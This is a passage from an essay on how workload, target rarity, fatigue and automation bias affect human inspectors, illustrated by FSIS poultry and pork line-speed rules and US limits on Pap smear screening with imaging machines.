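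Training saved less time on safe bags, cutting the average from 10.0 seconds to 8.4. Almost all bags at a real airport are safe, so those 1.6 seconds are a better guide to how much faster a trained screener could work. An employer who raised the quota to match the 37% drop in time for bombs would take away more time than training had saved.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

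Later experiments have found the effect in other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists replications with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in professionals too, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

People can miss extremely rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the gap may be because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items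 looked like.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up earlier when they haven't found one.

A stricter threshold can be sensible when faults are rare. Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 2, and a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of items are faulty, a threshold of 1 does the least total harm, and she misses 16% of the faults. If only 0.1% are faulty, the best threshold is about 2.2, and she misses 56%. Fewer faults get through in total because there are fewer of them, but each one is far more likely to get past her.

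Inattention is harder to defend. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's mind wandering as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. Some misses in the laboratory may also be hasty key presses, since people can catch their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer.

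Even if a workload cap gives an overseer enough time to search each item, she could still miss many of the rarest faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms.

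Planted faults look more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people looked for a rare T among Ls, while the researchers scattered known targets through the task and gave feedback after each one. People then missed fewer rare targets. A second experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit was greater for the kind planted more often. A factory that tests its inspector only with crushed valves may therefore help her spot crushed valves but do little to help her find hairline cracks.

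### Presorting and automation bias

Presorting makes faults rarer by design. At the cylinder plant, the camera left the inspector with only 10 of the day's 60 faulty cylinders. Suppose she used to miss 10% of the faults and now misses 30% because they are so rare. She then lets through 3 faulty cylinders instead of 6. With the camera working, fewer faulty cylinders reach the public as long as her miss rate stays below 60%.

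But if the camera stops removing faulty cylinders one morning and nobody notices, all 60 reach her. At a miss rate of 30% she lets 18 through, three times as many as before the plant bought the camera. She may recover as she starts to see more faults, but at first she has no reason to be extra alert. The faults that a working camera misses may also be harder to spot, which would make her record before the camera arrived a poor guide to how she'll do with it.

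*Automation bias* is over-reliance on a machine's output. A checker may miss a fault because the machine didn't flag it, or reject a sound item because the machine did. In both cases she relies on the machine's answer instead of examining the item herself.

This undermines the usual case for having two checks. If the camera misses 10 of 60 faulty cylinders and the inspector independently misses 10% of those, only one gets through. If she assumes that any cylinder the camera passed is sound, all 10 may get through, though the plant would still report two checks on every cylinder.

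Automation bias and the rare-target effect can look identical in a log of rejections. One way to distinguish them would be to tell inspectors that the camera is off for part of a shift, while keeping the number of faulty cylinders the same. If inspectors catch more faults during that period, they had been relying on the camera. Otherwise, rarity or difficulty is the more likely explanation.

A machine may be better than a person at finding a particular fault, so relying on it isn't always a mistake. People can also trust a machine too little. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and a program flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy scans. About one flag in 23 is correct. A radiologist who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss the next flag too, even if it marks a real cancer. AI tools that help clinicians search images have been less effective in use than theory predicted,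 and vision researchers are testing whether the rarity of disease is part of the reason.

### Long watches and too little work

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth began studying how long airborne radar operators could keep watch before they started to miss signals. Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move around a blank white dial in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip.

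Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Their accuracy in spotting skips fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. It stayed low without a break, but a break restored it fully. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert during the two-hour watch. Phoning them after an hour to urge them to try harder sharply improved their performance, but warning them in advance about a supposed danger period had no effect. The call may have helped more by interrupting the watch than by encouraging them.

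Other laboratories have repeated the finding for decades. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, reproduces early curves from three of them. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

The review finds no agreement on what causes the decline. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they become less able to detect it. Some early researchers thought the pace of events explained the conflict, with reluctance dominating in slow tasks and loss of sensitivity growing as events come faster. If so, a faster line would make checkers less able to detect signals, and changing their threshold for reporting wouldn't restore that ability. More recent work has challenged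 the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because looking away or daydreaming produces a similar pattern in the data.

Mackworth's participants had one pointer to watch, and almost nothing happened, so his experiment is evidence about *underload*, in which too little work harms performance. It would fit the Yerkes-Dodson law, the old idea in psychology that people work best under moderate stress and do worse with more or less. A firm could reasonably give a bored overseer more to do, and her performance might improve.

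An overseer on a fast line can be bored and rushed at the same time, because she must respond to every item and hardly any contain a fault. Underload therefore doesn't always justify raising her quota. More of the same items would leave her less time for each without making the work more interesting. A change of task or a break might help more.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The rare-target effect is the finding most likely to apply in other settings, because researchers have found it in trained screeners and radiologists as well as in volunteers. But the 7% and 30% miss rates come from one set of pictures, and they don't carry over to a hospital or an airport, where the targets and the consequences of mistakes are different.

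Professionals' scores on tests where faults are common probably overstate what the same people would catch in work where almost everything is sound. Half of the bags in the test by Ghylin and colleagues contained a bomb, and half of the images that Whitaker and Cox used were abnormal.

The effects of time pressure transfer less reliably between jobs. The search formula fits the behaviour of real screeners, and the double-speed experiment used real radiologists, but neither gives a safe quota for another job. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, argue that anyone deciding how to divide inspection between people and machines needs data on how human accuracy changes with speed. A factory could collect its own data by planting the same mix of faults, at a realistic rate, at several line speeds. Each test would need to run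 over whole shifts, because a ten-minute trial would miss both fatigue and the vigilance decrement.

The form of oversight also matters. On a slaughter line, line speed sets an inspector's seconds per carcass, so she can't take longer over a doubtful bird or save time by giving up early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* (2024) attributes misses of rare targets in moving displays to how much evidence people require, not to how soon they stop looking. The formula fits concurrent supervision and on-call assistance less well, because a controller may be looking at the wrong aircraft when trouble starts, and a remote operator may still be busy with an earlier request for help.

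## Poultry and pork inspectors on faster slaughter lines

In the United States, the Poultry Products Inspection Act requires government inspectors to carry out a post-mortem inspection of "the carcass of each bird processed". The Act is a headcount mandate, since it doesn't limit how fast the birds may pass. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the Department of Agriculture that employs the inspectors, caps the speed of the slaughter line by regulation. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposes to raise the cap for young chickens from 140 birds a minute to 175.

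A cap makes ratio creep easier to see. The owner of the cylinder plant could triple his inspector's load without telling anyone, but FSIS has to publish a proposal, give its reasons and invite comments before it can raise the cap for every plant.

### What counts as inspection

In 1997 FSIS began a pilot in 20 chicken, five turkey and five hog plants. It based the pilot on a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, in which a plant identifies the steps where contamination can enter and monitors them itself. In the first version, plant employees examined the carcasses and government inspectors watched the employees.

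The inspectors' union sued, and in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the law required government inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves rather than oversee other people's examinations. FSIS then changed the pilot so that an inspector looked at every carcass after the plant's employees had sorted them. The union sued again, but in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Veneman* (2002) the same court accepted the new arrangement.

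Neither decision set a minimum time for inspecting each bird. FSIS had to keep an inspector on the line, but it could redesign the job so that the inspector looked briefly at each carcass after someone else had checked it.

### From 1.7 seconds a bird to 0.34

Under the older Streamlined Inspection System, which some plants still use, up to four inspectors share a line. They look for visible defects, pick out unacceptable carcasses and parts, and tell plant employees what to trim or reprocess. Under the New Poultry Inspection System, which FSIS introduced in 2014, plant employees do the sorting, trimming and washing first. One inspector, standing just before the chiller, then looks at the birds the employees let through.

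| System | Line speed (birds a minute) | Inspectors on the line | Birds a minute per inspector | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined | 140 | 4 | 35 | 1.7 |
| New system, 2014 limit | 140 | 1 | 140 | 0.43 |
| New system, waivers and 2026 proposal | 175 | 1 | 175 | 0.34 |

Most of the increase in the supervision ratio came without any increase in the top line speed. The 2014 system quadrupled the number of birds per inspector by taking three of the four inspectors off the line. The 2026 proposal would raise that number by another 25%, to 175 birds a minute, leaving the inspector about 0.09 seconds less for each bird. She would inspect 10,500 birds an hour, compared with 2,100 under the older four-inspector system.

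If a defect took one second to find on average, the search model would give a miss rate of 18% under the streamlined system, 65% at 140 birds a minute and 71% at 175. These figures don't account for differences in the inspector's job across the three cases. FSIS argues that inspectors can work faster under the new system because the birds they see are more likely to pass.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete. An inspector saves time when she no longer has to direct the trimming of damaged birds, but she still has to look at the whole carcass to know that it is clean, and a clean carcass takes as long to check as it did before. A timed study would have to measure how much of the old 1.7 seconds went on looking and how much on giving instructions. Presorting also makes defects rarer, which tends to make people miss a larger share of them.

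A fairer comparison would include the sorters. Suppose a plant puts four sorters on a line running at 175 birds a minute, and they divide the birds equally. Each bird then gets 1.37 seconds from a sorter and 0.34 from the inspector, the same 1.7-second total that an inspector gave it under the older system. However, four-fifths of that time now comes from employees of the company that profits from the speed. With two sorters, the total would fall to about one second.

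### From pilot to waiver to general limit

FSIS originally proposed a limit of 175 birds per minute for young chickens under the new inspection system, because plants in the pilot had run at up to that speed. After reading the public comments, it decided it needed to see how other plants coped, and the final rule of 2014 set the limit at 140. The 20 chicken plants from the pilot received waivers that let them continue at up to 175.

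In 2017 the National Chicken Council, a trade association, asked FSIS to let plants run at any speed at which they could maintain *process control*, meaning that their food safety system consistently kept hazards in check. FSIS denied the petition in January 2018, but said in the same letter that it would consider waivers allowing plants outside the pilot to run at up to 175 birds per minute.

To get a waiver, a plant needed at least a year under the new system, a *Salmonella* rate within the agency's standard, and no recent enforcement action over public health. It then had to test for *Salmonella* at least weekly and for general bacterial contamination daily, and share the results. It also had to run at least one line routinely above 140 birds per minute, because FSIS wanted data from fast lines. Eighteen of the 20 pilot plants met the new conditions.

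Although FSIS stopped accepting waiver applications in March 2020, saying that it would have enough data, existing waivers continued. The regulation behind them allows exemptions "for limited periods" to permit experimentation, but by 2024 the 44 plants with waivers were slaughtering about 3.1 billion young chickens a year, a third of the national total.

The 2026 proposal would make 175 birds per minute the limit for every young chicken plant under the new system and drop the special conditions. FSIS says the conditions were meant to help it learn whether plants could maintain process control at higher speeds, and that it now knows they can. Plants would still have to sample for bacteria before and after chilling and reassess their safety plans before speeding up.

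This reasoning relies on evidence from plants that had good records when they applied for waivers and could lose the waivers if their performance declined, but a plant that speeds up under the new rule wouldn't need a good record. FSIS replies that the waiver plants are similar in size and operations to the ones most likely to speed up. That similarity strengthens the comparison, but plants of the same size can have very different *Salmonella* results.

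The evidence for turkeys is thinner. FSIS proposes to raise their limit from 55 birds a minute to 60. It bases this mainly on data from the one turkey plant that still has a waiver, and it acknowledges that these data are limited.

It also asks whether to allow chicken lines to go above 175. It points out that every European Union country except the Netherlands has no fixed national limit and lets veterinary authorities judge whether each plant's speed is compatible with animal welfare and food safety.

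### A limit based on what the inspector can do

The current regulation doesn't specify where on the line the speed limit applies. The proposal would define "maximum line speed" as the speed at which an inspector can effectively carry out the inspection, though elsewhere it defines the term as the time needed to do so, presumably by mistake. Inspectors already tend to measure the speed at the point of inspection, so the definition would mostly confirm what they do.

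In principle this is the right basis for a workload cap, because it starts from what one person can do, but it only works if someone measures that. If 175 is simply the highest speed that the pilot plants used, the definition just provides a new justification for an existing number. To set the limit properly, FSIS would need to measure how many visible defects inspectors catch at 100, 140 and 175 birds a minute, then decide at what speed the number of missed defects becomes unacceptable.

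FSIS offers a second safeguard. Its *Constituent Update* (2026) emphasises that the inspector in charge of a plant could order it to slow down whenever inspectors can't adequately check each carcass or the plant loses process control. The proposal mentions how the birds are presented and the flock's health as possible reasons. It also covers cases where inspectors can't perform the inspections the law requires, which could include an inspector being unable to keep up.

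Inspectors have a real power to slow the line, which matters for the power test of nominal oversight. But an inspector who misses a defect usually doesn't know it. She can tell when birds arrive dirty or badly hung, but not that she would have caught four more diseased birds that hour on a slower line. Records of how often inspectors slow lines running above 140 birds per minute, and what happens when they do, would help show whether they use this power.

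### What the faster lines are worth

FSIS expects plants to gain more than they spend. In its middle estimate, 58 plants speed up, with benefits of $386 million a year and costs of $202 million, mostly for inputs such as extra labour, training and equipment, leaving a net gain of $184 million. The net gain falls to $96 million if only 23 plants speed up and rises to $225 million if 85 do. All three estimates assume that lines run 15% faster, which would take a line from 140 to 161 birds a minute, well below the proposed limit.

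The 58 plants slaughtered about 3.6 billion birds in 2024, so the middle estimate comes to about five cents a bird. A small increase in harm could cancel that. If faster inspection let through one more harmful carcass in every 10,000, and each one cost the public $500 in illness and lost work, the added harm would also be five cents a bird. Both the rate and the $500 are invented, but they show how precisely FSIS would need to know the miss rate to be confident that the public benefits overall.

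A plant gains from giving each inspector more birds because inspection no longer limits its output. It saves no wages, since inspectors are government employees. In its announcement, published in Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026), the department calls the current limits "outdated bottlenecks" and promises lower grocery prices. The National Chicken Council says the change will help American producers match foreign competitors' speeds.

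FSIS took comments on the proposal until 20 April 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026) still described it as a proposal in May, and as of early October FSIS does not appear to have issued a final rule on line speeds for chickens, turkeys or hogs.

### The line speed study

The main evidence that 175 birds per minute is safe for consumers comes from a study that FSIS commissioned from the risk analyst L. A. Cox, *Higher line speed in young chicken slaughter establishments does not predict increased Salmonella contamination risks* (2021). It covers the 97 young chicken plants that operated under the new system between July 2018 and July 2019, some with waivers and some without.

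FSIS supplied each line's speed and operating hours and the results of routine checks. Cox used machine learning and several kinds of regression to look for a relationship between line speed and two outcomes: whether carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella*, and the number of *noncompliance records*. Inspectors write these records when a plant breaks a regulation, and the analysis covered those involving food safety and process control. FSIS reports that neither outcome was significantly higher in plants with waivers than in slower plants without them.

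The study is useful evidence against the fear that faster lines spread much more *Salmonella*, but it is limited by how plants got waivers. FSIS gave them only to plants that met its *Salmonella* standard and had clean recent records, while the comparison group could include plants that would have failed those conditions. A good plant could therefore get somewhat worse after speeding up and still look no worse than the average slow plant. Following the same plants before and after they sped up would address this problem. Several waiver plants also ran at between 140 and 160 birds per minute, so the study provides weaker evidence about 175 than its sample size suggests.

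The study also doesn't measure the inspector's own performance. Suppose 100 birds with visible signs of disease reach her in a day, and she catches 70 of them at 140 birds a minute but 55 at 175. A *Salmonella* test wouldn't reveal that her miss rate had risen from 30% to 45%, because many visibly diseased birds carry no *Salmonella* and many birds that do carry it look healthy. Noncompliance records could even fall as inspection gets worse, because inspectors write them and can only record the problems they notice.

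One FSIS check comes closer to measuring what line inspectors miss. Inspectors working away from the line examine samples of 10 birds for faecal contamination, signs of blood poisoning and poor trimming. If they take the birds after the line inspector's station, any defect they find is one the line inspector missed. But if one bird in 1,000 leaves the station with a visible defect, a 10-bird check will find one only about once in every 100 tries. Sending marked test birds down the line at different speeds would measure misses more clearly, with far fewer birds.

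FSIS bases its claim that inspectors can work effectively at 175 birds a minute on the pilot itself, which it evaluated in 2011. *More Disclosure and Data Needed to Clarify Impact of Changes to Poultry and Hog Inspections*, a 2013 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Department of Agriculture hadn't thoroughly evaluated the pilots over time, even though it had said it would.

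### Should the inspector be on the line at all?

Defenders of the new system can argue that the germs that make people ill are invisible, which is a stronger argument than claiming that a third of a second is long enough to inspect a carcass. A chicken plant can meet the government's standard with up to 9.8% of its carcasses testing positive for *Salmonella*, and an inspector would pass nearly all of those carcasses however long she looked. An inspector who leaves the line can check whether the plant is cleaning its equipment, following its safety plan and reacting to bad test results. One dirty machine can contaminate thousands of birds, so she may prevent more illness this way than by looking at carcasses.

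In 2019, FSIS argued that offline work by pork inspectors was more effective at improving food safety. In its risk assessment, it concluded that moving inspectors offline was unlikely to increase *Salmonella* on hog carcasses. Hands-on inspection can also spread germs between carcasses, because inspectors cut and handle one after another.

I think most of this is probably right about *Salmonella*, but it does less for the 2026 proposal than it first seems to.

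It justifies taking three inspectors off the line, which FSIS did in 2014. Going from 140 to 175 birds per minute leaves the same single inspector on the line. The faster line does let a plant finish the same number of birds in 20% fewer hours. FSIS could use the hours saved for offline checks, but only if the plant doesn't fill them with more birds.

The argument also weakens FSIS's evidence. If looking at carcasses does little to reduce *Salmonella*, the rate would stay just as steady if inspectors stopped looking, so a steady rate can't show that they are still looking properly.

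FSIS also has a zero-tolerance standard for two dangers that inspectors can see, faecal contamination and signs of blood poisoning. The inspector before the chiller is the last person on the line who can stop an affected carcass. Offline checks need staff too, and The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* reports that the department has fewer people to inspect plants than it used to. The article also quotes Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that calls large poultry and hog plants hotbeds of disease and wants more oversight of them.

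If defenders are right that looking at each bird hardly matters, the line inspector's work is close to nominal oversight by the effect test. Congress could amend the Act to require the offline work instead. As the law stands, FSIS has to keep her on the line, whether or not that is the best use of an inspector.

### Pork

Hog lines are much slower, with a long-standing limit of 1,106 hogs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Several inspectors can share a line, so that interval isn't the time one inspector has for each animal.

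FSIS's *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection* (2019) created an optional system for hogs in which plant employees sort and trim before government inspection, much as they do with chickens. FSIS claimed that the new system protected public health at least as well as the existing one. The rule also removed the line speed limit for plants that joined, letting each choose a speed at which it could maintain process control.

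The meatpackers' union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, challenged both the faster lines and the reduction in inspectors. In March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the removal of the speed limit because FSIS had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The court left the rest of the rule in place, so plants kept the new division of labour but went back to the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour. The court did not rule on whether inspectors could do their job at higher speeds.

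FSIS then let six plants run faster in a trial that began in 2022. Their top speeds ranged from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour, or one hog every 3.0 to 2.5 seconds, and they accounted for about 19% of the market hogs slaughtered in 2024. In its pork proposal, FSIS (2026) says the trial confirmed that plants could maintain process control at these speeds, and it again proposes to remove the limit. Its middle estimate of the net benefit is $253 million a year, almost all of it for the industry.

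Removing the cap would shift the burden of justifying line speed from the plant to the inspector. Under a cap, a plant that wants to go faster has to apply for a waiver and provide data. If there is no cap, the plant can speed up without approval, and an inspector who thinks the line is too fast has to order it to slow down while managers track the lost hog production. Even an inspector with full legal authority may hesitate to do that over a doubt she can't prove.

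Since 20 July 2026, a separate rule has no longer required pork inspectors to cut into the jaw lymph nodes or feel the internal organs of every hog, though they may still do so when they suspect a defect. Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026) reports that the rule does not change line speeds. eCFR's *Post-Mortem Inspection* still requires a "careful" examination of every carcass, but that takes less time by eye than by hand and knife, so the change could make a faster line easier to defend later.

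FSIS justifies the visual approach partly on the grounds that inspectors condemn few hogs, but a low count can also mean that they miss disease. The agency's other reason, that disease usually shows in the visible condition of the carcass, is stronger if inspectors have time to see it.

### Injuries to plant workers

The proposals also affect the people who cut up the animals. An FSIS-commissioned study found that 81% of the poultry workers it evaluated were at high risk of muscle and joint disorders. The risk rose with the number of pieces each worker handled per minute, but not with the speed of the evisceration line, partly because faster plants put more people on each job. FSIS concludes that limiting line speeds is a poor way to prevent injuries and that it has no authority to regulate worker safety. But according to The New Republic's *New Trump Rules Will Make Meat Processing a Lot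 Deadlier*, the two scientists who led the study wrote that their results "do not support the Proposed Rule" and that FSIS shouldn't allow faster lines until plants reduce the risk.

Plants can protect their workers from a faster line by hiring more of them, so that each one handles no more pieces than before. The proposal would have one inspector check 175 birds a minute, but FSIS could likewise add a second, which would give each inspector 0.69 seconds a bird.

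## Limits on how many Pap smear slides one person may screen

Unlike the poultry rules, which limit line speed, American rules for Pap smears limit how many slides one person may screen, to 100 a day. That limit hasn't changed since the 1992 regulation, but a laboratory can now lawfully give one person 200 smears a day if a computer has searched them first, because the government counts each of those smears as half a slide.

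### What the screener looks for

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide and stained. A *cytotechnologist*, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* described the job in 1990 as looking through hundreds of thousands of cells to find a handful that might indicate cancer. The cytotechnologist passes suspicious smears to a pathologist. She can report the rest as negative, and usually no one else looks at them.

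Most of the abnormal cells a screener finds show early changes that doctors can treat before they become cancer. A pathologist may correct her false alarms, though some women have an unnecessary biopsy. If she misses an abnormal cell, the woman gets a normal result and nobody follows it up. Abnormal smears are also uncommon, so the rare-target effect makes her more likely to miss them. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* that more than nine in ten smears at a large Dallas laboratory were negative.

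### The Pap mills and the 1988 law

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush". *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) credits the article with opening the way to a new law. Some laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per slide in an eight-hour shift. In the television documentary *The Pap Test*, the pathologist Jared Schwartz recalls that a few laboratories "were doing almost criminal work".

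Two senators held a hearing in January 1988. Witnesses there said that as many as 20% to 40% of Pap results were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Such a wide range suggests that nobody had measured the error rate well. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which argued against the regulation that followed, called some of the press coverage naive and sensational.

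Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments later that year. Under the regulations that carry them out:

- One person may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, in no less than an eight-hour day, counting her work at every laboratory.
- If she screens for fewer hours, her maximum falls in proportion. Four hours of screening allow 50 slides.
- A supervisor must set her a limit of her own, based on her performance, and reassess it at least every six months.
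- The laboratory must have a second person re-examine 10% of the smears that she reports as negative.

Under the rule, 100 slides is an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", as Roberson (2012) quoted it to a federal advisory committee.

The 10% check gives the supervisor less information than it seems to. Suppose a cytotechnologist reports 90 smears a day as negative and one in 200 of them contains an abnormality she missed. The second reader rechecks nine of the 90, so one of these missed abnormalities reaches the second reader about once every 22 working days. Even if the second reader catches every one, the supervisor has only five or six misses to review after six months. If the cytotechnologist's miss rate rose by half, the supervisor would have trouble distinguishing the increase from chance.

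A limit of 100 slides in 480 minutes allows an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* that the 100-slide limit came from expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that it had no scientific backing. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists lower daily limits in other countries: 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy.

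Regulators enforced the new rules by closing 10 cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, less than 1% of the total, according to the CDC, the national public health agency. If a cytotechnologist exceeds her limit, the laboratory has to rescreen everything she read that day. But Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the pathologists' college, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. Managers checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but forgot to adjust for hours worked. Bredt pointed out that even a laboratory that reads one smear a year could break the rule by reading it in four minutes, because the limit depends on the time spent screening.

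### How half a slide doubled the limit

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks out the 22 fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. If these all look normal to the cytotechnologist, she can report the smear as negative without searching the rest of the slide. If any looks abnormal, she has to review the whole slide. FocalPoint, a rival machine that selects 10 fields, followed in 2008. Both machines presort, like the camera at the cylinder plant, but they remove the clean parts of a slide, whereas the camera removed faulty cylinders.

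The FDA allowed the product labels to set limits of 200 slides a day for the first machine and 170 for the second. Nobody had to amend the limit of 100, because the laboratory regulations already required users of such machines to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

Laboratories then disagreed about how to count a slide that got both kinds of review. In July 2010 the FDA told them to use the same weights for both machines. Gutierrez gives the minutes shown in the table for each weight.

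| Type of review | Counts as | Implied time | Daily maximum if every slide gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes | 100 |
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes | 200 |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes | 66 |

If a share *r* of the slides needs both reviews and the rest need only the selected fields, the daily maximum is:

100 ÷ (0.5 + *r*)

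If 5% of slides need both, the limit is about 182 a day, and if 15% do, it is about 154. The 2010 notice therefore tightened the limit for any laboratory that had treated 200 as the maximum regardless of the mix. It also made the half-slide the standard unit, so a record can show 100 "slides" for a day when someone read 200 women's smears.

Adjusting the count can be reasonable. Laboratories already counted some specimens from other parts of the body as half a slide because the cells covered only half the glass. If a computer halves the work, a limit that ignores this would waste scarce staff time. But it is hard to know whether half is the right fraction. According to Gutierrez, researchers in the trials behind the machines' approval recorded hours worked and slides completed, but not the time spent on each slide.

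The CDC later timed 102 cytotechnologists. For slides that got only a full manual review, the median time was close to the 4.8 minutes per slide implied by the limit of 100. Basing the limit on the 75th-percentile time, which a quarter of the measurements exceeded, could require changing it.

In 2016 Gutierrez proposed giving each cytotechnologist individual weights, which the imaging system would update from her previous two to four weeks of work. This would suit people who work at different speeds. But if the weights simply followed her own times, each slide would count for less as she sped up, and eight hours of work would count as 100 slides at any pace. The cap would then limit her hours but not her speed. Gutierrez suggested keeping each weight within a range taken from the timing study, perhaps between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which would at least set a minimum weight per slide.

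### Detection above 100 slides a day

Two studies followed individual cytotechnologists as their workload rose. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) covered three people using the older imager, and a study by Levi and colleagues covered three using FocalPoint. The volunteers, who differed in experience and natural speed, raised their output over three phases lasting six to eight weeks. The researchers told them they had no minimum to reach.

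The two studies had similar results. When cytotechnologists screened more than 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, ordered fewer full reviews and detected fewer abnormalities. Elsheikh later wrote that in most of the misses, abnormal cells were visible in at least one of the fields that the computer had selected for the cytotechnologist to examine.

The studies counted every smear as one slide. Under the FDA's method, 100 smears count as only 65 slides if 15% need a full review, so detection was falling while about a third of the legal daily allowance was still unused.

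Six people are a small sample, and the fastest phase always came last, so tiredness or boredom with the study may have contributed. Still, these studies compare the same person at different workloads, as the double-speed experiment with radiologists did.

The half-slide rule may also discourage full reviews. If a cytotechnologist sees a doubtful cell and lets it go, the smear counts as half a slide toward her limit. If she checks the whole slide, it counts as one and a half and takes three times as long. At a laboratory that prioritizes volume, she therefore has a reason to judge the cell normal.

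A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended much lower limits. As Elsheikh (2012) presented them to the federal advisory committee, a person would screen for no more than seven hours and 70 slides a day, with at least 15% of slides getting a full review. That allows an average of six minutes a slide, more than the federal rule implies for a full search without a computer. If the 70 refers to actual smears, as in the studies, it comes to about 45 on the FDA's count, less than half of what the law allows. Without the minimum share of full reviews, a laboratory could keep to 70 slides and still rush the doubtful ones.

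In *Statement before the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee on Workload Recommendations*, Birdsong (2012) endorsed the proposal on behalf of another professional body, the American Society for Clinical Pathology. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) thought almost any lower limit would help but that changing the number alone would not be enough. Some laboratory directors disagreed. Bredt told Paxton that 100 was arbitrary and that some people might even do better at higher volumes because they get into a rhythm.

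### How a maximum becomes a quota

Bredt estimated that laboratories had set 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists at the maximum limit. If that is right, the requirement for individual limits had almost no effect, since people's abilities can't be that similar. In 2010 the FDA also complained that supervisors were not setting individual limits as the law required, and warned that the maximum was never a productivity target.

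Cytotechnologists may screen fewer slides than the limit of 100 allows. Moriarty doubted that most reached their maximum, because few spend more than seven hours of a working day screening. When the first imager arrived, she heard rumours that an owner had told staff they couldn't leave until they had done 200 slides, but she knew of no one who worked that way. Such an order might not break the cap, because the rule sets a minimum number of hours for 200 slides and the owner could keep staff late enough to meet it.

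High workloads attract laboratories because they lower the cost per smear. If a cytotechnologist costs $480 a day, each smear costs $2.40 at 200 a day and $6.86 at the task force's recommended 70. A laboratory that follows the recommendation has to compete with others that don't, and most customers can't see the difference in miss rates. Managers can also cite the legal maximum as apparent official approval when someone objects that the pace is too fast.

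Hologic (2021) repeats in the label for its ThinPrep imager that the maximum should never be an expectation for daily productivity. But on the sales page for its newer system, *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, the company advertises that counting each review as half a slide "increases workload potential".

### Whether computers find more disease

Elsheikh, whose work showed the danger of high volumes, acknowledged that many studies had found more disease with imaging systems than without them. But he thought the most striking result was the increase in productivity.

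FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes the best comparison, a trial of Hologic's Genius system, which photographs the whole slide and uses AI to pick out a gallery of suspicious cells. Four laboratories reviewed 1,994 smears. Each laboratory had three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist, and every team read all its laboratory's smears three times, at least two weeks apart: by microscope alone, with the older imager, and then with Genius. A panel of experts supplied the correct answers.

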